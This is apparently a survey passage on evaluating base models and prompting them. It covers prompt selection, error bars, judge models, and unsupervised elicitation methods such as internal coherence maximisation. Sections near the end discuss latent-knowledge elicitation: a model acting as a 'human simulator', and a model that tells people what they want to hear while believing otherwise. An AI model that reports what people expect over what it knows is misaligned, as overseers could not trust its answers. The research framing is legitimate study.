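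They measured the difference on nine base models, from a small version of GPT-2 with 82 million weights to the largest GPT-3. The task was to complete facts such as a person's birthplace, for 41 kinds of fact with about 12 candidate prompts each. They chose a prompt by cross-validation on five labelled examples. They put four examples in the prompt, measured the probability of the correct answer to the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. They also tried a method that needs less computation, which predicts each example from those before it. For both methods, they averaged over all 120 orders of the examples.

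Perez and colleagues found that prompts chosen by cross-validation were only slightly better than random ones. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which was identified with held-out examples, and closed 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation had about a 56 per cent chance of beating the average prompt and about a 27 per cent chance of lowering accuracy by some 13 points. With the largest GPT-3, it found the best prompt 21 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a random pick.

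Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated what models can do with a few examples. This is a fair criticism of the label "few-shot", but it matters less to a user who can label a hundred examples, as long as they count those examples as part of the data the method needs. The same examples might be more useful in the prompt, since Bertsch and colleagues found that large numbers of demonstrations can raise accuracy a great deal.

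Choosing the prompt with the highest measured score also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and a user tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the highest of the 20 will typically be about 79 per cent by chance. Using the same questions for every prompt reduces this bias but does not remove it. Getting an unbiased score for the chosen prompt requires testing it on new questions.

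### Choosing a prompt without labels

A user with no labelled examples can still compare prompts by looking at the pattern of a model's answers. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, pick the prompt with the highest mutual information between inputs and answers:

I = H(average of the answer distributions) − average of H(each answer distribution)

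H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The first term is high when the model uses all the answers about equally often across all inputs. The second is low when the model is confident in its answer to each input.

Suppose that with one prompt, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for half the reviews and 0.1 for the rest. The average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the prompt's score is the difference, 0.53 bits. With another prompt, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for every review. Both entropies are then 0.47 bits and the score is 0, because the answers carry no information about the reviews.

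Sorensen and colleagues tested this with 20 prompts on each of eight datasets, using base models from 124 million to 175 billion weights. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen prompt beat the average one on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90 per cent of the gap between the average prompt and the best. The method was much less dependable for smaller models. On one reading comprehension test, the correlation between mutual information and accuracy was 0.70 for the largest GPT-3 and −0.50 for GPT-Neo 2.7B.

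These results look much better than those of Perez and colleagues, but the tasks and prompts differ, and Sorensen and colleagues had 500 unlabelled inputs per dataset. With this method, a prompt that makes the model confidently call good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive" would score as well as a correct prompt. A handful of labelled examples would reveal the error.

Even with labels, it is often unclear which prompt is best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 7 billion weights, using five random draws of questions. With 200 MMLU questions per draw, the rankings for Qwen2.5 7B had an average correlation of 0.86 between draws, but two draws agreed on the top prompt only one time in ten. For Mistral 7B, the top prompt was different in each of the five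 draws.

Most of this instability comes from prompts with similar scores, while the bad ones are easy to spot. Picking the wrong winner from a group of near-equals costs little. To be more cautious, Du and colleagues subtract a penalty for variation:

cautious score = mean − z × (standard deviation / √K)

K is the number of draws, and z is set to 1. Choosing by this score did better than choosing by the mean in six of 18 combinations of model, task and sample size, worse in four and the same in eight. The largest gain was from 22.8 to 31.2 per cent, for Qwen on 50 mathematics questions. These results modestly support the penalty, mostly when data are scarce.

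### Testing a family of equivalent prompts

Small changes in layout can change a base model's score a lot, so a score from one prompt may not represent how equivalent prompts would do. Multi-prompt evaluation reports the scores of a set of equivalent prompts. The mean estimates how a reasonable version chosen at random would do, and the lowest score shows how badly an unlucky choice could do.

The lowest score and the spread are comparable only between tests that use the same set of prompts, whereas quantiles vary less with the choice of prompts. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the median for typical performance, the 95 per cent quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5 per cent quantile for a user with no experience of writing prompts. A claim that a prompt works reliably should rest on the 5 per cent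 quantile.

The obstacle is cost, since 100 prompts and 1,000 questions make 100,000 runs. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues, PromptEval, runs a small share of these and estimates the rest with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

θ is the quality of the prompt and β the difficulty of the question. The software spreads the runs so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often, and then fits the θs and βs to the results. On MMLU, PromptEval could accurately estimate the quantiles for 100 prompts at the cost of running two prompts in full.

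The formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every question. Sadrieh found that few wordings are best or worst on every example, which casts doubt on this assumption. Such differences may cancel out over many questions, so the estimated distribution can still be good when predictions for single questions are poor.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, offer a simpler method for very small budgets. It ignores question difficulty, treats each prompt as having its own success rate, and fits a smooth curve to the distribution of those rates. With 300 runs on MMLU data, its estimated distribution was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for the basic version of PromptEval. A fuller version of PromptEval, which also uses information about the prompts' text, was more accurate with larger MMLU budgets and on another benchmark.

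The set of prompts should include the kinds of changes a real user might make, not just changes in wording. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the task instruction from beside the input to an earlier position. This lowered accuracy on sentiment and news classification by 6 to 47 points for all five of their main models, but made little difference on two sets of reasoning questions. They also found no reliable link between model size and spread among ten instruction-tuned models of up to 7.6 billion parameters.

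### Error bars

A score on a sample of questions is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language models. If n independent questions give an accuracy of s, the standard error is:

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured accuracy. A prompt that gets 70 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly lie between 61 and 79 per cent. With 1,000 questions at the same measured accuracy, the interval narrows to between 67 and 73 per cent.

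The formula gives false precision when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. The clustered standard error adds a term for this:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s) )

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they always agree, each group counts as a single question. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

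The same problem arises when a researcher tests several prompts on the same questions. Ten prompts and 200 questions give 2,000 scores, and at 70 per cent accuracy the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point. If the prompts nearly always succeed and fail on the same questions, the true standard error is close to 3.2 points. The researcher should therefore group the scores by question when calculating it. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does these calculations from a table of per-question results.

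Shared questions are an advantage when comparing two prompts, because the researcher can subtract the scores question by question:

SE(difference) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If each prompt has a standard error of 4.6 points and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 4.6, compared with 6.5 for two separate samples of questions. An 8-point lead on 100 questions would be within the range of chance. The test would need about 900 questions to distinguish a 3-point lead from chance.

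Repeated runs reduce the part of the error that comes from random generation. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly distributed, answering each question K times multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Scoring a base model by the probability it gives the correct answer reaches that limit in a single pass.

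Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly varies across a set of true-or-false questions, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions. The test should use the same temperature as the user will. Repeated runs at that temperature also measure something users care about, although a prompt that must succeed on all of several runs needs a stricter test.

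### The 2026 grid of test set-ups

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) combined several of these choices in one experiment. It tested 12 instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups. In 24 of them, the model wrote its answer, and each set-up paired one of four prompt formats with one of six orders of the options. The other two compared the length-normalised probabilities of full answers. Parupudi chose set-ups that evaluators already use, and none was designed to confuse the model.

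Gemma 4 31B scored between 31 and 89 per cent depending on the set-up. It ranked first in the standard set-up but had the widest range of the 12 models. Four models came first in at least one set-up. Gemma 4 31B came first in all 12 set-ups that used plain or bracketed letters without a special instruction, and Qwen3 14B came first in all six that used digits. Two other models each came first in one set-up, but their margins of one and three questions were too small to distinguish from a tie.

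To compare the choices, Parupudi varied one at a time and counted the questions that a model got right every time.

| What varied | Share of questions always right, average of 12 models |
|---|---|
| Order of the options | 60% |
| Prompt format | 40% |
| Scoring method | 31% |
| All three | 11% |

For nine of the 12 models, varying the scoring method reduced reliability the most, even though it had the fewest variants (three, compared with six for option order) and so fewer chances to change an answer. Test reports should therefore state the scoring method first, although many leave it out.

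The full-answer prompts did not show the models the list of options, so changing the scoring method also changed the task. Gu and colleagues found that the same change lowered the base model Llama 3 70B's score by almost 25 points, so a large drop for strong models is to be expected. The grid shows that switching between these two common procedures matters a great deal, but not how much scores would change if the models saw the same prompt and only the method of reading the answer differed. It also rests on just two full-answer prompts and does not separate wrong answers from answers the software could not read.

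The grid included no base models or demonstrations and ran at temperature 0. Few-shot prompts might narrow the range by showing the format, but base models might widen it. All the questions had four options, and in one of the four benchmarks the standard order always put the correct answer first. Excluding that benchmark reduced the number of models that could rank first from four to three.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, reached a different ranking with instruction-tuned models from four families. They measured consistency, the share of equivalent prompts that produced a model's most common answer to a question. On factual questions, consistency was 0.94 for rewording, 0.87 for changes of format and 0.49 for changes in the order of the options. They did not vary the scoring method, so they could not test whether it mattered more. The disagreement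 about order and format may come from the choice of models. In Parupudi's grid, Llama 3.2 3B got 29 per cent of questions right in every order, compared with 80 per cent for Gemma 4 31B. Kamal and colleagues do not give their models' sizes.

### Judge models for open-ended answers

A letter of advice or a short story can't be checked against an answer key. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge may score each answer or pick the better of two.

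*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, the best-known test of this kind. It has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, role play, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up, so the model has to keep to the task for two turns. A judge model, originally the instruction-tuned GPT-4, marks each answer from 1 to 10 or compares two models' answers. Researchers have since used MT-Bench on prompted base models.

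Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices between answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85 per cent of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66 and 63 per cent. GPT-4 could therefore stand in for an expert about as well as another expert could. But people often disagree about which answer is better, so a small difference in average marks means little.

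Judges also have systematic biases, which averaging over more questions does not remove. When the order of the two answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 per cent of the time. To test for a preference for length, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 in 9 per cent. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, but the data were too limited to confirm this.

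A judge's preference for length or a familiar style is a particular problem for base models, because their correct answers may be plain or badly laid out and lose marks for it. A prompt that adds headings and a friendly opening can also raise the mark without improving the content. A tester should mark accuracy separately from presentation and check whether longer answers win more often.

Even a good judge may measure something other than ability. The *Olmo 3* report includes AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge compares answers to everyday requests and a statistical correction removes the effect of answer length. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.9 on it, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 26.2. But on a 2025 mathematics competition, the Qwen2.5 model scored 13.4 and the reasoning-trained model scored 56.3, so a user who relied on the judge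 to choose a model for mathematics would have picked the weaker one.

A judge model also works from a prompt, so its verdicts can change with the wording. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites evidence from ProSA, an earlier study of prompt sensitivity, that evaluations using judge models are especially vulnerable to prompt changes on complex reasoning tasks. It is better to check answers with a rule or an answer key where possible.

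### A protocol for one prompt on several tasks

Suppose a user has written a few-shot layout for a base model and wants to know whether it works for five tasks, each with its own demonstrations. The procedure below combines the methods above. Its numbers are a reasonable starting point, not an established standard.

1. Decide what counts as success before running anything. For example, the prompt might have to reach 80 per cent on every task in nine out of ten equivalent versions. Fix the model, temperature, stop sequence and maximum length, and use the same settings as in real use.

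2. For each task, collect about 250 labelled questions that do not appear in the prompt. Use 50 to develop the prompt and lock the other 200 away. Keep one whole task out of development too, because a layout can suit the tasks its author had in mind and fail on others.

3. Choose the scoring method for each task. If the user will read the model's text, score the text. Probabilities of letters and full answers are useful for diagnosis, because a model that does well on these but badly in writing probably has a problem with format and not with knowledge. Save every reply, and check about 50 by hand against the software's verdicts.

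4. Write ten equivalent versions of the prompt. Vary the separators, the order of the demonstrations, the position of the instruction and the names of the labels. Leave the meaning alone, and don't drop a version because it scores badly.

5. Add two controls, one without demonstrations and one without the question. The first shows whether the demonstrations help, and the second shows how far the model gets by favouring certain answers.

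6. Run all ten versions on the same 200 questions for each task. This takes 10,000 runs for five tasks, plus the controls. If that is too many, give each version a balanced sample and use PromptEval or the method of Tironi and colleagues to estimate the distribution. With 50 separate questions per version, the lowest of ten equally good versions would come out about 10 points too low by chance, so the raw minimum would be misleading.

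7. Report the mean, the lowest score and the spread for every task, with standard errors that treat each question as a group. Compare the prompt with its controls question by question. Don't rely on an average over tasks, since four scores of 95 per cent and one of 40 average 84.

8. If the temperature is above 0, repeat a subset of the questions at least four times and record how often the verdict changes.

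9. For open-ended tasks, show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. Record the lengths of the answers, and have people grade a sample without knowing which prompt produced them.

10. If the results lead to a change in the prompt, test the new version on fresh questions. The old 200 are now part of its development.

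## Prompts built from the model's own labels

People usually write and test few-shot prompts using questions with known answers, but for some tasks nobody has those answers. A base model may have learned abilities from its training text that people can't check, such as spotting a subtle flaw in a long proof. If people label the demonstrations for such a task, some labels will be wrong, and the model may copy the mistakes.

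*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which researchers posed in 2021. It contrasts a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents about the world, with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so demonstrations that people can check fit both, just as "France -> Paris" fits both capitals and largest cities.

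### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a way to label examples without an answer key. In internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a base model labels the items itself, and software searches for the set of labels that fit together best. People supply the items, the question and the possible labels. The software scores a set of labelled items D with this formula:

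U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

P(D) is called mutual predictability. For each item xᵢ, the software prompts the model with all the other items and their current labels as demonstrations, then records the log-probability of the label yᵢ. I(D) counts contradictions under a simple rule for the task. For example, two solutions to one mathematics problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ. The number α sets the balance between the two terms and normally starts at 50.

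The search works as follows:

1. Pick a few items, typically eight, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, preferably one related to items that already have labels. The search can also return to a labelled item, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the item the label that the model finds most probable after the other labelled items.
4. If this contradicts another label, compare the consistent options for the two items and choose the one with the highest score.
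5. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), and otherwise undo it.
6. Go back to step 2.

T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2 per cent chance after 1,000 steps, so the search explores less over time. Wen and colleagues found that the search often got stuck in a poor solution when every item started with a random label, while starting with no labels gave the model too little context to infer the task.

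### A four-item example

Suppose the task is to label these claims True or False:

```
1. 17 + 25 = 42
2. 17 + 25 = 32
3. 12 x 3 = 36
4. 12 x 3 = 15
```

The search happens to start by labelling claim 2 True. It then picks claim 1, and the model labels that True as well. The two claims can't both be true, so the software compares three options: only claim 1 is true, only claim 2 is true, or neither is. If the first option scores best, the search corrects the wrong starting label instead of rejecting the correct new one.

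The table compares four complete sets of labels, using invented probabilities, natural logarithms and α = 1. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | **−0.89** |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
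| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |

The all-True set is the most predictable, because after three Trues a model predicts a fourth. It fails to score highest only because its labels contradict each other. In practice, without the consistency rule, ICM nearly always gave every item in one of Wen and colleagues' datasets the same label. The last row swaps the meanings of True and False throughout, which is also coherent but less natural.

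At α = 50 the penalty for contradictions is relatively small, and the all-True set would win, scoring −14 against −45. That may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and added the repair step. The formula also has no term for truth, so it rewards any set of labels that the model can predict from one another, whatever concept they express.

### Results without human labels

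Wen and colleagues turned three datasets into true-or-false tasks. The model judges solutions to school mathematics problems in GSM8K, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and which of two assistant replies is more helpful and harmless in Alpaca. They used base Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two tasks, and 2,048 to 2,560 training items per task.

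The table gives accuracy in per cent. CCS is an earlier unsupervised method that looks for a direction in a model's internal states along which contradictory statements get opposite answers.

| Task | No demonstrations | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM's labels worked about as well as correct ones. On Alpaca they beat labels from human annotators, but the human labels were noisy. Each training pair had one person's label, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These did worse in many-shot prompts on all three tasks, so accuracy alone doesn't explain ICM's results.

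A fourth task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators had about 60 per cent accuracy on the test posts. ICM reached 80 per cent, the same as with correct labels.

Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant without human labels. They had Claude 3 Haiku label 6,000 pairs of replies with ICM, and used these to train a reward model, which scores replies to train another model. After labelling the rest of a dataset of nearly 400,000 pairs in this way, they trained a final reward model, which got 75.0 per cent on a standard test, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained on human labels. They then used the ICM-based reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. It beat an assistant trained with the human-label reward model in 60 per cent of comparisons.

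The judge in those comparisons was another Anthropic reward model, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the assistant. With 5,000 training pairs, ICM slightly beat human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on average for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two hard test sets, one of them in maths, most reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66 per cent. ICM can only use what the model already knows, and here human labels seem to have added to that.

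### How much a simpler prompt achieves

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of this success needed ICM's search. They used the same four tasks and base models, and measured the share of the possible gain that each method recovered:

share recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (many-shot with correct labels − zero-shot)

The simplest method was a few-shot prompt with random labels, half True and half False. On the three main tasks, it recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap. This result extends the 2022 finding, that random labels often do little harm, to newer base models and to judgements of truth and quality. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example scored within 1 point of a prompt with correct labels.

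Random labels did less well on GSM8K, where accuracy stopped rising at about 61 per cent with four examples. With correct labels it kept rising, to about 68 per cent with 16. On the author-gender task, random labels did significantly worse than no demonstrations, apparently because the instruction had already made the task clear and bad labels could only mislead the model.

Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap with repeated self-labelling, which they call bootstrapping:

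1. Have the model label some items without demonstrations.
2. Put eight of these items into a prompt with the model's own labels, half True and half False, and have it label a new batch.
3. Put 128 items from that batch into the final prompt, again with the model's labels.

After each round, the software also made the labels consistent. If the model had accepted two solutions with different answers to the same problem, the software kept the one with the higher score, along with any others that gave the same answer, and marked the rest False. Self-labelling with this rule recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. Further rounds added at most 1 or 2 points. Using only the labels the model was most confident about helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but made little difference after more rounds.

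Fine-tuning models on their own labels recovered 91 to 99 per cent of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Even fine-tuning on random few-shot labelling recovered 62 to 96 per cent.

These results are strong evidence that a base model's zero-shot score can greatly understate its ability. Where correct labels matter, as on GSM8K, the model can produce most of the useful ones itself. For a user with many unlabelled items, two rounds of self-labelling are an easy first attempt.

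Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that such different procedures give similar results because both favour answers that are probable together, even if other answers are more probable individually. In their example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody uses it on only one. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips are each more common, at 35 per cent, but only 17.5 per cent of people combine them, so the best joint guess is mayonnaise on both.

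In this theory, repeated self-labelling approximately samples sets of answers that are jointly probable, while ICM maximises a quantity closely related to that joint probability. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that rises the better the model's existing expectations fit the true answers. However, the proof assumes there are some correct labels to learn from, and the link to learning without any is a conjecture.

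Whether ICM's objective matters is still disputed. A mentor of the January study wrote in a comment on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the study's results had made them more sceptical that mutual predictability was responsible for ICM's performance. Another commenter, who was replicating ICM, found that consistency was a much larger factor. But self-labelling may raise mutual predictability even when it isn't the objective, because each new label depends on earlier ones.

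The best recent evidence for ICM comes from Mahbub, Pei and Feng's *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). They had base models label survey answers for particular countries and political groups, then gave these labels to instruction-tuned models as demonstrations. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels gave 71.7 per cent accuracy on a global opinion survey and correct labels gave 71.2. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent gave accuracy roughly 8 points lower, so coherence matters beyond the accuracy of each label. They did not compare ICM with repeated self-labelling, though, so the study doesn't show that ICM's more compute-intensive search is necessary.

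### Reproduction, leakage and scale

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its official code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the gender task, it peaked near 65 per cent and fell to about 60. Knowing when to stop the search would require correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

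ICM has worked for others. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran it on four base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* and got at least 81 per cent agreement with human judgements on a sample of 2,024 everyday moral questions. It did much worse at comparing how pleasant two outcomes were, where Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 52 to 60 per cent. Wen and colleagues had doubted their own results, and one of them repeated the work on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code. The method can evidently work, but users can't count on getting it to work with the published code.

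It is also slow, because each proposed label requires rescoring all the existing ones. Labelling n items therefore takes at least about n²/2 passes through the model, or about 33,000 for 256 items. With Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end processors, this took hours. Repeated self-labelling with up to 128 demonstrations took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 items.

The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem, because its consistency rule leaks information from the answer key. For each question, the rule forces answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all share a label in the key. If the model can tell that London is wrong, the rule marks the other three wrong too.

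A summary of the method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, gives a milder rule: two different answers can't both be correct. Removing the consistency rule made ICM only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, so the leak probably accounts for a limited part of the score. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaking rule for comparison, so it affects their TruthfulQA results too. ICM's published scores may be somewhat too low because its prompts had the trailing space described earlier.

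When the training sets grew from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, correct labels raised fine-tuned accuracy by about 10 points, but most of the self-labelling methods gained nothing, and some fell to 50 to 55 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach the model new things as well as bringing out what it already knows, which would explain why its own labels are no longer enough. They did not test ICM at this scale.

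### When the model has the wrong concept in mind

ICM can't find a concept that isn't already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked Llama 3.1 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Correct demonstrations would have revealed the preference.

The model may also know too little about the concept. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM brought no significant gain in predicting Nigerian opinions, perhaps because the training text contains too few Nigerian opinions. Having people answer the four questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy by more than 30 points to 70 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for four randomly chosen questions. Some models are too weak overall. With OLMo 3 7B, ICM's demonstrations did worse than no demonstrations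 on three of four datasets.

More worryingly, the model may find a coherent concept other than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets to test for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). They used Llama 3.1 base models to test random few-shot prompts, repeated self-labelling and several methods that read a model's internal states. They left out ICM because self-labelling had produced similar labels with much less compute.

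In one test, the model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by one of the two answers at random. This lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The model seems to respond to the most noticeable difference between the solutions, and an expert's opinion is far more noticeable than punctuation or tense.

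The model also judged political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. When prompted to judge whether each statement was factually correct, the model still gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, with both kinds of few-shot prompt. Self-labelling did better on online comments, where it was the only unsupervised method that clearly separated sexually explicit comments from toxic ones when prompted to.

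Unbalanced data also caused problems. When at least 99 per cent of the computer command sequences were safe, no method that relied on those sequences ranked safe ones above malicious ones more than 75 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. This matters because a user without labels can't check whether a dataset is balanced.

Self-labelling can also produce confident labels for questions that have no correct answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with statements of political values, the method labelled the mathematics well but was about as confident about the politics. Averaging many predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped with some of these problems but solved none of them reliably.

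Some of these tests are artificial. For instance, the professor's wrong answer appears in the prompt, whereas a real popular mistake would be spread through the training text. Such a mistake might be harder to avoid because the model would have learned many other beliefs that fit with it. The mistake and these beliefs would help predict one another, so ICM could give a human simulator's answers an excellent score.

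### Knowledge beyond what people can check

The author-gender task is the only one here on which a base model clearly beat people, which shows that a base model can have an ability its users lack. But Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75 per cent on it with no demonstrations and about 78 with correct ones, so self-labelling had little room to improve the result. Wen and colleagues had measured a much wider gap, from about 65 to 80 per cent. The prompt format may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

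The human labels for that task were also close to random, at 53.8 per cent correct on the training posts, so there was probably no strong, shared mistake for the model to imitate. A harder test would use questions on which people confidently agree on a wrong answer but the model could give the right one. The mentor of the January study singles out this case, in which a model can predict what people want to hear but believes something else. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful base models.

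Making models larger might help, though the evidence is indirect. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extended mutual predictability to free-form answers and compared the scores with a public ranking of chat models. Base models were the best judges, and the scores from larger ones matched the ranking more closely. But the ranking is based on people's preferences, so matching it doesn't show whether a model has recognised a truth that most people would reject.

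## Example conversations that make a base model act as an assistant

Most of the tasks covered so far have short answers, but an assistant has to respond to whatever its user types, so no set of question-and-answer pairs can cover the job. One way to prompt a base model to act as an assistant is to write several conversations in which an assistant does well, then let the model continue with the next one. Askell and colleagues tried this in 2021 on seven base models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights.

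### The 2021 prompt

The prompt consists of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a person and an AI assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before the team had built any tests, and nobody tuned the wording to raise scores. The user's message goes after the last conversation, and "Human:" is the stop sequence.

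The researchers wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They defined a harmless assistant as one that, among other things, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. But none of the 14 example conversations they gave the model shows the assistant refusing a request or someone trying to manipulate it.

### Choosing the better of two replies

The team wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply. Roughly 50 tested helpfulness, 50 honesty and 50 harmlessness, and the rest covered other behaviour. A model passed if it scored the better reply higher. The team used the mutual-information score because the replies differed greatly in length.

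Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. With the prompt, scores were higher and rose faster as model size increased. The larger models also improved on harmlessness, which the prompt never demonstrated. Askell and colleagues call this "mildly encouraging but unsurprising", because larger models are better at picking up what a prompt implies.

With 50 questions in a category, a score of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, so the trend across model sizes is better evidence than any single score. The test is also easier than real use, because a model that ranks a refusal above a harmful reply might not write a refusal itself.

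The second test was TruthfulQA, whose creators chose questions on which larger models tend to do worse. The team used models with the prompt trained into their weights, a method described below. The largest models improved slightly, and larger models now seemed more accurate than smaller ones. Putting sample TruthfulQA questions in the prompt helped much more than the 14 conversations did. A general assistant prompt is therefore a weak substitute for examples of the task when the user knows the task in advance.

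### Toxic language

For the toxicity test, the researchers drew 1,000 sentence openings from a public collection, half labelled toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each from 0 to 1. Without the assistant prompt, average toxicity rose steadily with model size. The prompt lowered toxicity, and on toxic openings this reduction grew with model size and became large at about 13 billion weights.

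This is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it seems. Instead of the opening alone, the prompted models got a user's request to finish the sentence with "something non-toxic", followed by the start of a reply in which the assistant promised a harmless completion. Some of the reduction may come from that request and not from the assistant's character. A stricter measure scores only the most toxic of the 25 continuations. With toxic openings, the prompt raised this score for the smaller models and lowered it only for the larger ones.

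*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's base model Gopher, similarly found that toxicity did not increase with model size when a different prompt made the models answer as a dialogue assistant.

### Small models and the cost of the prompt

A long prompt about being a good assistant might make a model worse at other things. To check, Askell and colleagues gave two sets of Python problems to versions of their models with extra training on code. The prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. They attribute the lower scores to the prompt confusing small models.

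The pattern did not hold on every test. The prompt slightly lowered the models' accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, and the drop did not depend much on model size.

### What human raters preferred

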